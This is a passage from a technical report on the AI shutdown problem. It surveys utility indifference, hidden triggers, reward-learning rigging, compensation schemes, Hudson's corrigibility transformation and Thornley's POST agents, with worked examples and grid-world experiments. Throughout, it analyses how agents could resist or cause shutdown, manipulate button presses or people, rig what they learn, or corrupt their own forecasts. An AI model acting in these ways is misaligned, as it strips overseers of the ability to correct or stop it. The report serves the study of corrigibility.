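### Learning that neither trigger fired

The scheme also depends on the agent never finding out that neither trigger fired. The derivation here is original to this report. After any history that rules out both triggers, both indicators are zero in every possible continuation, so the agent's utility is zero whatever it does. It has no preference between shutting down and carrying on, or between obeying its operators and fighting them. It is indifferent to the button only because it is indifferent to everything, and nothing in its utility function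 would make it respond to a press.

Evidence that only makes the triggers less likely has no such effect. If it divides both probabilities by a thousand, every policy's expected utility is also divided by a thousand, so their ranking stays the same. The agent becomes indifferent between policies only when both probabilities reach zero, so an inspector who gave it increasingly strong evidence against the triggers would see no change in its behaviour until the evidence became conclusive.

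Armstrong and O'Rourke's third condition excludes this case by assumption. They point out that the condition would fail if the robot knew that no human had checked a person's ID, but that this is "something that it cannot know in the world model as constructed". The programmers of a real machine would have to keep that fact hidden from it.

The agent may even have a reason to look for this information. Suppose the die lands well before the button might be pressed, and the agent must prepare for either continuing or shutdown. The outcome is worth 10 if it prepares correctly and 6 if it doesn't, so without further information the agent expects 8 in the cases it cares about. Inspecting the die reduces the outcome's value by 1 but tells the agent which preparation is right, so it expects 9 in those cases and chooses to inspect. If ε is 0.001, it then discovers 99.8% of the time that neither trigger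 will fire, and loses all motivation, including to obey.

A quantum event at the last moment would remove this incentive, because the agent would have nothing to inspect beforehand. Afterwards, an agent that sees an unpressed button will pursue U_N whether or not the blocking trigger fired, so it has no reason either to find out whether it fired or to avoid finding out, and a maintenance log could be enough to reveal it.

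### What causal indifference improves

The hidden triggers physically imitate causal indifference, in which the agent imagines someone intervening to block or press the button. With imagined interventions there is no die to inspect, so the agent cannot discover that neither trigger fired. It still makes bad bets and still has a motive to prevent resistance in advance.

Carey and Everitt find that causal indifference improves on the 2015 balancing term, which they call utility indifference, mainly because it leads the agent to prepare for shutdown. In the construction machinery example, an agent that leaves out the halting code gains 0.01 under U_N and loses 1,000 under U_S. The 2015 term compensates the agent for that loss, but causal indifference does not, so the causally indifferent agent writes the code.

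For the same reason, Carey and Everitt can prove a stronger conclusion from weaker assumptions. They now assume only that some obedient policy exists, rather than that every best plan leaves the agent able to obey. They also no longer need each instruction to have a positive probability under every policy. They conclude that the agent would obey a shutdown instruction even in circumstances where its own policy ensures that none will come.

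Both results make the large assumption that the agent's best policies leave the overseer vigilant about asking for shutdown. Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to make this true. The imagined interventions determine whether the button is pressed, so the overseer's knowledge can't affect that part of the calculation. If writing an honest progress report lowers U_N by 0.01 and changes nothing else, the agent doesn't write it. An overseer who knows very little can still be vigilant by asking for shutdown all the time, but with better information they could ask less often.

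### Learning a reward from people

People might press a button because they have concluded that the agent should pursue a different goal. The button is then one way for the agent to learn its reward function, and the question is whether the agent can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time.

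They define a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history is complete. This definition is broad enough to include a rule by which the agent writes down its own reward and then adopts it. They then define two properties that a good process should have.

A process is unriggable if no policy can change the expected reward function, starting from any history. The expected reward function gives each outcome the average of the scores that the candidate reward functions give it, weighted by each candidate's probability. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, compares unriggability to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect an observation to move their beliefs in a particular direction.

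A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, or at least its probabilities. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment μ its own probabilities for the reward functions, such that for every complete history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent cannot expect to change its beliefs about the environment in one direction.

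Learning processes that sound sensible can fail these tests. In the post, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks one at random and adopts the answer, it is properly learning a fact about the world, though perhaps not the fact people had in mind. If it first works out which guard is truthful, and adopts that guard's answer only once it is certain, it can rig the process. For example, if it has nearly identified the truthful guard, expects the answer "cake", and would find death much easier to provide, it can stop investigating or force the guard to give the other answer.

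### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 by the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor reward function. The learning process is the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

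| The child's beliefs | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will say banker, or both will say doctor, with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | No | No |

In the first case, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking either of them. In the last case, the answer depends on which parent the child asks, so the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

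In the middle case, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the banker reward is certain and this environment is still possible, so any rule η must assign the banker reward to it. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same argument requires η to assign the doctor reward to it. No rule can meet both requirements, so the process is influenceable.

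Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother in the last case carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker and the doctor functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for any riggable process one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward in this way.

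### A diary, and a coin before a chess game

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains that the process in the middle case is unriggable only while the two kinds of disagreement between the parents are equally likely. If the child finds one parent's diary, one kind will probably become more likely than the other. The case resembles an agent with a fixed compensation, because the balance depends on what the child doesn't know.

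As an added example, suppose reading the mother's diary changes the probability that she will say banker from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, and the diary contains nothing about the father. Asking the father is always worth 5.5. If the probability rises to 0.8, asking the mother is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the child prefers to ask her by a margin of 2.7. If it falls to 0.2, asking her is worth 2.8, and the child prefers the father by the same margin. Being able to read the diary before choosing a parent is therefore worth 1.35, which is half the average size of the margin. The same formula gave the value of controlling the shutdown button.

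If the parents always agree, the mother's diary is equally informative about the father, and the child has no reason to prefer either. The post concludes more generally that a process that stays unriggable given extra information is uninfluenceable. Unriggability is thus a balance on average, relative to the observations the model allows, while uninfluenceability plays much the same role as statewise indifference.

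An agent can sometimes manipulate an unriggable process even without extra information. Before a game of chess, someone tosses a coin. On heads, the agent plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward is 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, so it only has to lose, which is much easier than winning. An agent that would win 30% of its games against a strong opponent can raise its expected reward from 0.3 to nearly 1.

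The agent has changed the relation between the reward and the side it plays without changing the probability of either. Stratified indifference had the same kind of loophole when the AI could reverse the correlation between people's choice and the worth of each goal.

### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues show that the two properties nearly coincide if one may redescribe the environments. Their Theorem 4 starts from any unriggable learning process, with a set of environments and prior probabilities for them. It states that there is another process, with another set of environments and another prior, such that:

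1. After every history and action, the new prior gives each observation the same probability as the old one did.
2. After every complete history, the two processes have the same expected reward function.
3. The new process is uninfluenceable for the new prior and environments.

The new process is not unique, and its environments can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to a fixed sequence of observations. The two processes have equal expected reward functions, so they lead to the same optimal behaviour.

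η assigns a reward function to each environment, so a richer set of environments gives more freedom to fit what each history requires. With two actions, two possible observations and two turns, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments. The new process may also use reward functions that were not among the original candidates. For example, let R_B and R_D be the banker and doctor reward functions, with all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely. One solution assigns 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D to the environment where both parents say banker, and 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D to an environment where they disagree. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the environment where both parents say banker and the one where only the mother does are equally likely, and their rewards average to R_B.

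The 2021 post offers a more intuitive version, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. This version has only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost could have, and that opinion determines the reward. The child would see the same answers with the same probabilities as before. But a diary would distinguish the two setups, because the ghost's diary would be equally informative about both parents' answers and a real mother's would not. The theorem preserves the probabilities of observations already in the model, but does not guarantee that a new kind of observation will have the same probabilities in both setups.

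It also does not eliminate manipulation. The chess process is unriggable, so by the theorem some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behaviour, and an agent that followed it would also lose on purpose. To construct such a process, it is enough to add environments in which the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails if it swaps them, or the reverse. No real coin behaves like this, but according to the introductory post, the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments.

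A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a different objection. Suppose the process always settles on a reward for making the human teacher smile. The agent can't influence which reward it learns, so the process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The two properties prevent the agent from manipulating the choice of reward function, but don't protect people from the agent when it maximises that function.

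### Experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it reaches neither, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

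They compared a standard agent, which learns in this way, with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by following a default policy. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and it closely resembles the policy counterfactual. The default here was to walk east to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Both agents learned by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning, and the experimenters ran each setup 1,000 times. The learned policies had these values:

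| What the parents say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent walks to the mother and back first, because the banker reward becomes certain only when it hears her answer. In the second row, the standard agent knows that either parent would say doctor, so it asks neither. It keeps the equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards and takes the money, which is worth nothing under the doctor reward.

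In the third row, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it ends up with the wrong career when the parents disagree. In the last row, the process is uninfluenceable, and the two agents behave alike.

The counterfactual agent does better partly by definition, since the experimenters scored both agents by the answer that its default policy would have obtained. The standard agent's behaviour in the first two rows is better evidence of a fault, because it either wastes four moves to be told something it already knows or avoids being told, whichever raises its score.

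Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This is the most awkward limitation for a shutdown button. The designers of an unriggable process must decide in advance what will count as evidence about the reward, but people want a shutdown button partly for situations that the designers did not foresee.

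## Compensation set by the agent's own current forecast

If programmers cannot foresee the right compensation, they can have it calculated when the agent's goal changes, using forecasts that reflect everything the agent has learned by then. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this method seamless transition. The agent pursues a reward R until some time t, planning as though it will pursue R forever. It then switches to another reward, R′, without having tried to speed up or delay the change.

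### Paying the difference between two forecasts

Just after the change, when the agent's history is h, it receives a corrective reward of

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

The first term is the most the agent could have expected under R by continuing, and the second is what it now expects under R′. If R′ rewards shutting down, C is a compensation equal to the unadjusted difference between the two terms, given that history.

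Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent maximising R′ + C acts optimally for R until the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. Before the change, the agent expects to earn V(R′, h) and to lose the same amount through C. These cancel, leaving V*(R, h), which the agent maximises by acting optimally for R. After the change, C is fixed and only R′ can still vary, so the agent maximises R′.

At the concert, the robot's goal would change from checking ages at the door to selling drinks at the bar. The compensation C cancels whatever the robot would gain from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. Later, it serves anyone who has one.

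Armstrong (2017) observes in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* that the same formula covers changes of policy as well as changes of goal. In each case, the compensatory reward is the value the agent expected before the change minus the value it expects afterward.

### Giving the agent a stake in the arrangement

A weakness of this arrangement is that the agent has no incentive to preserve it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. In the simplest case, the agent could remove the whole switching mechanism and keep pursuing R, since it expects V*(R, h) either way.

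They suggest paying slightly more:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε)V(R′, h),

where ε is a small positive number. Before the change, the agent then maximises V*(R, h) + εV(R′, h). It now has a stake in R′, which should make it more inclined to keep C, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it would probably still behave as their theorem describes. But its actions before the change are no longer guaranteed to be the best ones for R.

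In the concert model, ε has to be below 1/297, or about 0.0034 (this calculation is added here). By giving everyone a wristband, the robot loses an extra 1/600 of a point at the door and gains an extra 0.495 at the bar. If ε is above 1/297, the extra sales outweigh the loss, and the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband. If ε is below that, the robot's stake in the bar job is worth less than 0.0017 points, so it would give up no more than that to protect the arrangement, far less than the whole point it loses by asking one person for ID.

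A further added derivation shows that the conflict is sharper for a shutdown button. Suppose that removing the mechanism would leave the agent pursuing R, and that the chance of a press is p whatever the agent knows. A press is worth εV(R′) more to the agent than no press, and the mechanism as a whole is worth p times this residual gap. The agent therefore values the mechanism only if it also wants the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 0, ε makes no difference. If the programmers score shutdown at 100 and set ε to 0.01, the agent would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility to cause a press. If they score it at −100, the agent would sacrifice up to 1 unit to avoid a press and would prefer the mechanism removed.

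### A payment calculated after the coin has landed

When the agent has seen the coin before the button is pressed, V*(R, h) is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. An arm that presses the button on tails then triggers a compensation of 0, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

V*(R, h) is a forecast of what continuing would bring from the agent's present situation, whereas the 2015 balancing term averaged over the unpressed cases. The arm therefore can't change which cases V*(R, h) covers. The forecast is also defined when a press is certain, because calculating it requires only a model of what would happen if the agent continued.

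But h must not include the button press. Suppose, as an added example, that continuing is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it and the agent continues anyway, the operators will try to stop it in other ways, and continuing is worth only 4. A forecast based on a history that includes the press gives a compensation of 4, which leaves a residual gap of −6. The forecast should therefore include the coin but not the press, even if the agent observes both at once. This requires a model that can separate what the press reveals about the world from what it causes.

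### Alice and Bob

The September 2025 forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduced an argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the original corrigibility paper. In a dialogue, a computer scientist proposes scaling two utility functions so that the AI expects equal utility from each. MIRI answers that this works only for a moment, because after a setback the AI would press the button to collect the shutdown utility. The computer scientist's next idea fails as the 2015 balancing term did, because it gives the AI a reason to frighten its users into pressing the button after every setback. MIRI adds that several workshops of mathematicians produced no really good idea.

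One commenter replied that indifference, with a known correction for managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions at any moment. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device calculates how long Bob would take to reach each place and adjusts his pay by the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

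Bob has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from pressing it. If traffic changes during the day, the device uses the conditions at the time of the press. The device doesn't need any extraordinary ability to calculate, because Bob's reward could be specified in a long list of cases written in advance, or an actuary could work it out afterwards.

The narrow claim is correct under these assumptions, and it answers MIRI's objection about setbacks, because a setback lowers the compensation as well as the value of continuing. The comment also acknowledges a drawback, which is that Bob won't spend one extra minute on a route that passes close to both places. If that route would save 10 minutes on the way to the cathedral, and Alice has an even chance of pressing, it would save a net 4 minutes on average. Bob still refuses it, because his compensation never depends on how far he is from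 the cathedral.

MIRI anticipates part of this disagreement in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, where it says it regrets having framed the problem as a choice between continuing and shutting down. It wanted an AI that keeps learning its preferences from people. Such an AI might rip out the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy, or predict where the learning will end and then ignore people who say that it has gone wrong. A payment like Bob's removes the motive for manipulation, since he receives the same amount for every destination. It gives him no motive either to rip out the device or to look after it.

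Both sides model agents with expected-utility theory. Jan Kulveit and other commenters argue that this theory describes neither people nor language models well, so its difficulties may not carry over to real systems. Another commenter replies that it is still the best available theory of rational agents. If the critics are right, there is less reason for MIRI's pessimism, but also less reason to expect compensation like Bob's to work on a real system.

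### Facts that the forecast leaves out

Bob's device works only if it uses everything that Bob knows. Suppose he sees a traffic jam that adds 15 minutes to his journey to the bridge, and the device hasn't registered it. If Alice pressed the button, he would still get £10, which makes the cathedral worth as much to him as reaching the bridge in 20 minutes. The bridge is now 35 minutes away, so Bob would pay Alice up to £15 to press it.

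The agent stays indifferent if the forecast's partition is the same as the agent's or a refinement of it. The residual gap is then zero in every cell of the forecast's partition, so it averages to zero in each of the agent's cells, which are unions of those cells. For example, a device that knew about jams before Bob did would not break indifference. If the agent's partition is finer, the compensation is an average over states that the agent can tell apart, like the fixed 5 in the coin example, and indifference can fail. This is the earlier market result applied to forecasts.

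For the same reason, each revision of the forecast must take effect before the agent can act on the news that prompted it. Revising after each piece of news resembles the repeated trading that can complete a market with few assets, but if the device updates only every ten minutes, Bob has up to ten minutes to get the button pressed.

An agent might even arrange to be ignorant. In the comments on Armstrong's post *Double indifference is better indifference*, a reader describes an AI that wants paperclips, builds a subagent and goes to sleep for the rest of the game. The subagent will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and each unit makes one paperclip. The subagent can also press a button that changes the AI's goal to staples, of which it can make 42. If the subagent never presses the button, the AI expects 5.5 paperclips. If the AI instead designs the subagent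 to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the cases without a press average 8 paperclips, and compensation based on those cases makes the others worth 8 as well. This raises the AI's expected value from 5.5 to 8, just as the arm raised the coin's value from 5 to 10.

Armstrong replied that he had defined the scheme carelessly. Pressing the button should start a process that has a small random chance of failing to change the goal, and the compensation should be based on the cases in which someone pressed the button but the process failed. In those cases the subagent has 3 units on average, so the AI expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5 and gains nothing from the trick. The random failure plays the same role as the quantum event in the 2010 scheme.

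It also has the same side effect. A further comment on the post points out that such an AI would accept bets at any odds that it will never come to want staples. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related equivalence for events that the agent can't influence. An agent that treats such an event as impossible behaves exactly like one that gets a constant reward whenever the event happens, because the second agent can't change its reward in those cases.

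### Tampering with the forecaster

*Double indifference is better indifference* is mainly about an agent that corrupts its own forecasts. The compensation is whatever the agent's estimator calculates at the time of the switch, so an agent that expects a switch can increase its compensation by making its future self overrate the old goal and underrate the new one.

Suppose an agent's present goal, u, is worth 1 if a fair coin lands heads. People are about to replace it with v, which is worth 1 if the coin lands tails. After the switch but before the toss, the agent can take a bet that subtracts 0.25 whichever way the coin lands and adds 1 if it lands tails. The bet counts equally under both goals. Before the switch, the agent can replace its estimator. The table gives the values that its current estimator, which assigns heads and tails equal probability, would calculate.

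| Estimator in use at the switch | Value under v, with the bet | Average compensation | Total | Total with double indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current one | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One that is certain of heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One that predicts the coin correctly | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

With ordinary indifference, the agent does best by convincing itself that the coin will land heads. It then turns down a good bet, but the compensation outweighs the loss. Armstrong notes that the agent needs a working estimator, which limits how much it will distort its own but doesn't prevent a slight distortion. The agent is also no longer indifferent to the switch, because it gains from the distortion only if the switch takes place.

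Double indifference adds a second reward adjustment whenever the agent changes its estimator. This adjustment subtracts the compensation the agent now expects to receive later and adds the compensation that is correct according to its current estimator. In the second row, it subtracts 1 and adds 0. The agent would still bear the loss from the bad decision about the bet, so it keeps its present estimator. In the last row, it would still adopt the better estimator, because the adjustment doesn't remove the benefit of betting well. A simpler rule that cancelled every effect of a change would also remove that benefit.

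The second compensation term must also cancel later terms of the same kind, which makes the definition recursive. Otherwise, an agent could collect the later compensation by changing its estimator and then changing it back. Armstrong says that the sums converge when the utilities are bounded and there are finitely many possible changes, but leaves the general case open.

He also shows that the second payment is unnecessary when the estimators are sequentially unbiased, meaning that each one expects its successors' estimates to equal its own on average. The perfect predictor in the last row meets this condition because it will report heads half the time and tails half the time. Its compensations of +1 and −1 cancel on average, so ordinary indifference is enough. The estimator that is certain of heads does not meet the condition. As with unriggable learning, the agent may become better informed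 as long as it cannot expect its estimates to move in a chosen direction.

Double indifference depends on detecting changes to the estimator. An agent that distorted its forecasts in a way that wasn't detected as a change would receive the inflated compensation and never trigger the second compensation.

### Paying the forecast before the action

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson deals with tampering by changing when the agent gets its reward. Each action has two parts, a base action such as moving left, and a choice to accept or reject any update to the agent's goal that arrives through a proper channel. Shutdown counts as an update, and rejecting one costs nothing. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which is

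Q(s, a, reject) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them.

Q(s, a, reject) is the agent's forecast of its total discounted reward under the original goal if it takes base action a in situation s and rejects updates. δ is a fixed positive bonus.

An agent that can reject updates for free has no reason to pay for another way of avoiding them, so its best base action leaves the off switch alone. The transformed goal keeps this choice of base action, and the bonus then makes accepting better than rejecting. Hudson illustrates this with a person who will stop the agent if they can. With added figures of 10 for finishing the task, 1 for the cost of unplugging the switch and 0.5 for δ, the options are worth:

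| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on, accept updates | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent receives the bonus for accepting updates whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. It also gains nothing from the arm, because the coin is still worth 5 under the forecast's assumption that the agent ignores the press.

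Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions in every situation would stay the same if proper updates were guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. Hudson's first theorem is that the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible, where a basic goal is one that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The transformed agent also scores as highly under the original goal as an untransformed one would, up to the first update signal. This second claim assumes that the rest of the world responds the same way whichever goal the agent has. People may well treat corrigible agents differently, but Hudson expects this to benefit those agents.

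An agent can meet this definition of corrigibility and still unplug its off switch. Hudson acknowledges that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so doesn't lower its score, so disrupting the update channel must lower it. If taking the switch's parts added a net 0.1 to the score, the agent would unplug the switch and accept updates, scoring 10.6. Its goal would still count as corrigible, because it would want the parts just as much if updates had no effect.

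Like Bob, the agent makes no preparations for shutdown. Hudson says the original goal must motivate the agent to keep people informed and make shutdown safe. An extension covers subagents and successors by penalising the creation of incorrigible ones and letting the agent reject updates on behalf of everything it creates. A theorem shows that this works if the programmers can list the actions that create incorrigible agents, which Hudson recognises would be difficult in practice.

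The timing of the reward protects against tampering. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the reward depends on its present beliefs and goal, not on any changes the action makes to them. Since the agent cares only about immediate reward, it also has no reason to inflate later forecasts. Hudson proves that this protection holds for changes to the goal, even for agents that have learned to value the reward itself, and argues that the same reasoning covers beliefs.

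The agent must still report its forecasts honestly. Hudson obtains them from a second output of the agent's neural network, called a critic, which predicts the total reward for each action if the agent rejects updates. The critic shares most of the network with the part that chooses actions, so it draws on the same information, which is what Bob's device needed. But training can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes, so a critic might distort its predictions for the other actions to steer the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson has two critics compete in a zero-sum contest, which rewards accuracy and leaves both indifferent to which action the agent takes.

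### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal square. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down, one through a proper channel and the other through an improper one. A button could disable each tile, and the agent could also choose to ignore the proper signal. Hudson wanted it to disable the improper tile and accept shutdown from the proper one. The results over 64 training runs, with both tiles active at the start, were:

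| Version | Accepted shutdown | Ignored the proper signal | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to reject shutdown | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The transformed agent's 89% is about as high as possible, given how often the tile fires. In the last row, agents that could not ignore the signal went out of their way to disable the tile, which supports the theory behind the free choice. When the proper tile was already off, the transformed agent reached the goal in every run.

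The second experiment tested a change of goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision had a 90% chance of sending an update that would make the agent pick only ripe ones. In the grids with the most fruit, the transformed agent accepted an update 98% of the time, while the standard agent accepted one 5% of the time. Agents that couldn't reject updates avoided supervised fruit. They picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruit per test, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent.

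A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well in those grids, at 96%, but it worked less well where fruit was scarcer. Agents trained with it often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one. The 2015 desiderata forbid this motive to cause a press.

Hudson describes the results as preliminary and says the method still needs testing on large language models. The agent could not alter its critic in either grid, so the experiments support the claim about accepting updates but do not test the argument about tampering.

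## Agents with no preference between early and late shutdown

Another approach to the shutdown problem avoids compensation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between early and late shutdown, regardless of what each would bring. Once news has arrived, such an agent has no reason to give anything up for control of its shutdown button. Before then, however, it can still gain by arranging to be shut down in the unlucky cases.

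### A lack of preference that survives small improvements

On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if any improvement to one option, however slight, would make it always choose that option. It has a preferential gap if it would still choose at random after some improvements. For example, someone torn between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may still be torn after the mountain hotel adds a free breakfast.

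In the coin example with a fixed compensation of 5, a hint that raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.51 creates a residual difference of −0.1, and the agent then wants to prevent a press. It would not want to if it had a preferential gap wide enough to cover that difference.

Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem proves three theorems that point towards this idea. One, already described, is that an agent that prefers either the pressed or the unpressed outcome will often try to bring it about. Another is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button.

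The theorems assume complete preferences, so the agent has no preferential gaps. A useful agent ranks outcomes in which nobody presses the button at many levels, from worse to better. If its preferences are complete, any given outcome in which the button is pressed can be equal in its ranking to at most one of those levels, and the agent must have a preference between that outcome and every outcome at the other levels.

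### From POST to Neutrality+

A trajectory is the course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

A money-making agent of this kind prefers earning $3 to earning $2 if shutdown is early in both cases. It has no preference between earning $3 before an early shutdown and earning $500 before a late one.

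Real agents choose between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Thornley extends POST to lotteries by arguing that the agent will have preferences only between those with exactly the same possible trajectory lengths. The argument needs three more conditions. First, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Second, its preferences contain no cycles. Third, if it has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths, it must prefer every option that is better in nearly all states and worse in none.

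Thornley uses six options to show that the last two conditions rule out preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. The three states are equally likely, and for simplicity two of the three count as "nearly all".

| Option | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
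| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

The agent prefers each option to the next in two states and has no preference in the remaining state because the lengths differ there. It would have to prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F, and for the same reason F to A, so its preferences would be cyclic. With more states, the construction also works for a stricter reading of "nearly all".

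At an ice cream shop, a wheel decides which free flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, and derives a condition called Neutrality. Under this condition, the agent never accepts a worse outcome at some length just to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, suppose two lotteries leave the same lengths possible. If one is at least as good as the other given each length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses it.

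For example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of being shut down early, after making 1 paperclip, and a 0.1 probability of being shut down late, after making 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, but the probability of early shutdown falls to 0.1 and the probability of late shutdown rises to 0.9. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But allowing shutdown is better given either an early shutdown (1 against 0) or a late one (3 against 2), so a neutral agent allows it.

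This protection depends on resistance leaving the agent with less to put toward its goals. Thornley thinks it almost always will, since resisting uses time, energy or computing power. An agent might still block its shutdown button accidentally, for example by building a factory on top of it, so there should be several independent ways to shut it down.

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better given early shutdown and the other is better given late shutdown. Neutrality+ fills this gap. For lotteries X and Y that leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X if

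Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X offers given length l, u_l is the agent's expected utility for lotteries of that length, and the sums run over the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Suppose one action earns $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. Given early shutdown they are worth 1 and 0, and given late shutdown they are worth 1 and 3. The totals are 2 and 3, so the agent invests.

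The proof needs a common scale for utilities at different lengths. Programmers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one with a gain at the early length and the other with a gain at the late length. The two gains then count as equal. Suppose X has a higher total than Y. The proof first lowers X slightly, keeping its total above Y's, and makes all the lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to the result, A. The proof then moves utility between lengths in A, in small steps that each leave the agent indifferent, until the result, B, is at least as good as Y at every length and better at some. By Neutrality, the agent prefers B to Y. If the agent's preferences are transitive, and its indifference between two lotteries survives mixing both with a third, it must prefer X to Y.

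Such an agent acts as though each length had a fixed probability that it cannot affect. The programmers choose these apparent probabilities when they set the scale. Unlike the hidden triggers, this scheme does not depend on keeping anything secret from the agent, which can know the true probabilities.

If the agent were certain that resisting would prevent early shutdown, resisting and not resisting would no longer have the same possible trajectory lengths. The agent would then choose between them at random, so it might resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero, because if it did, no later evidence could change its mind.

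### The coin before and after the toss

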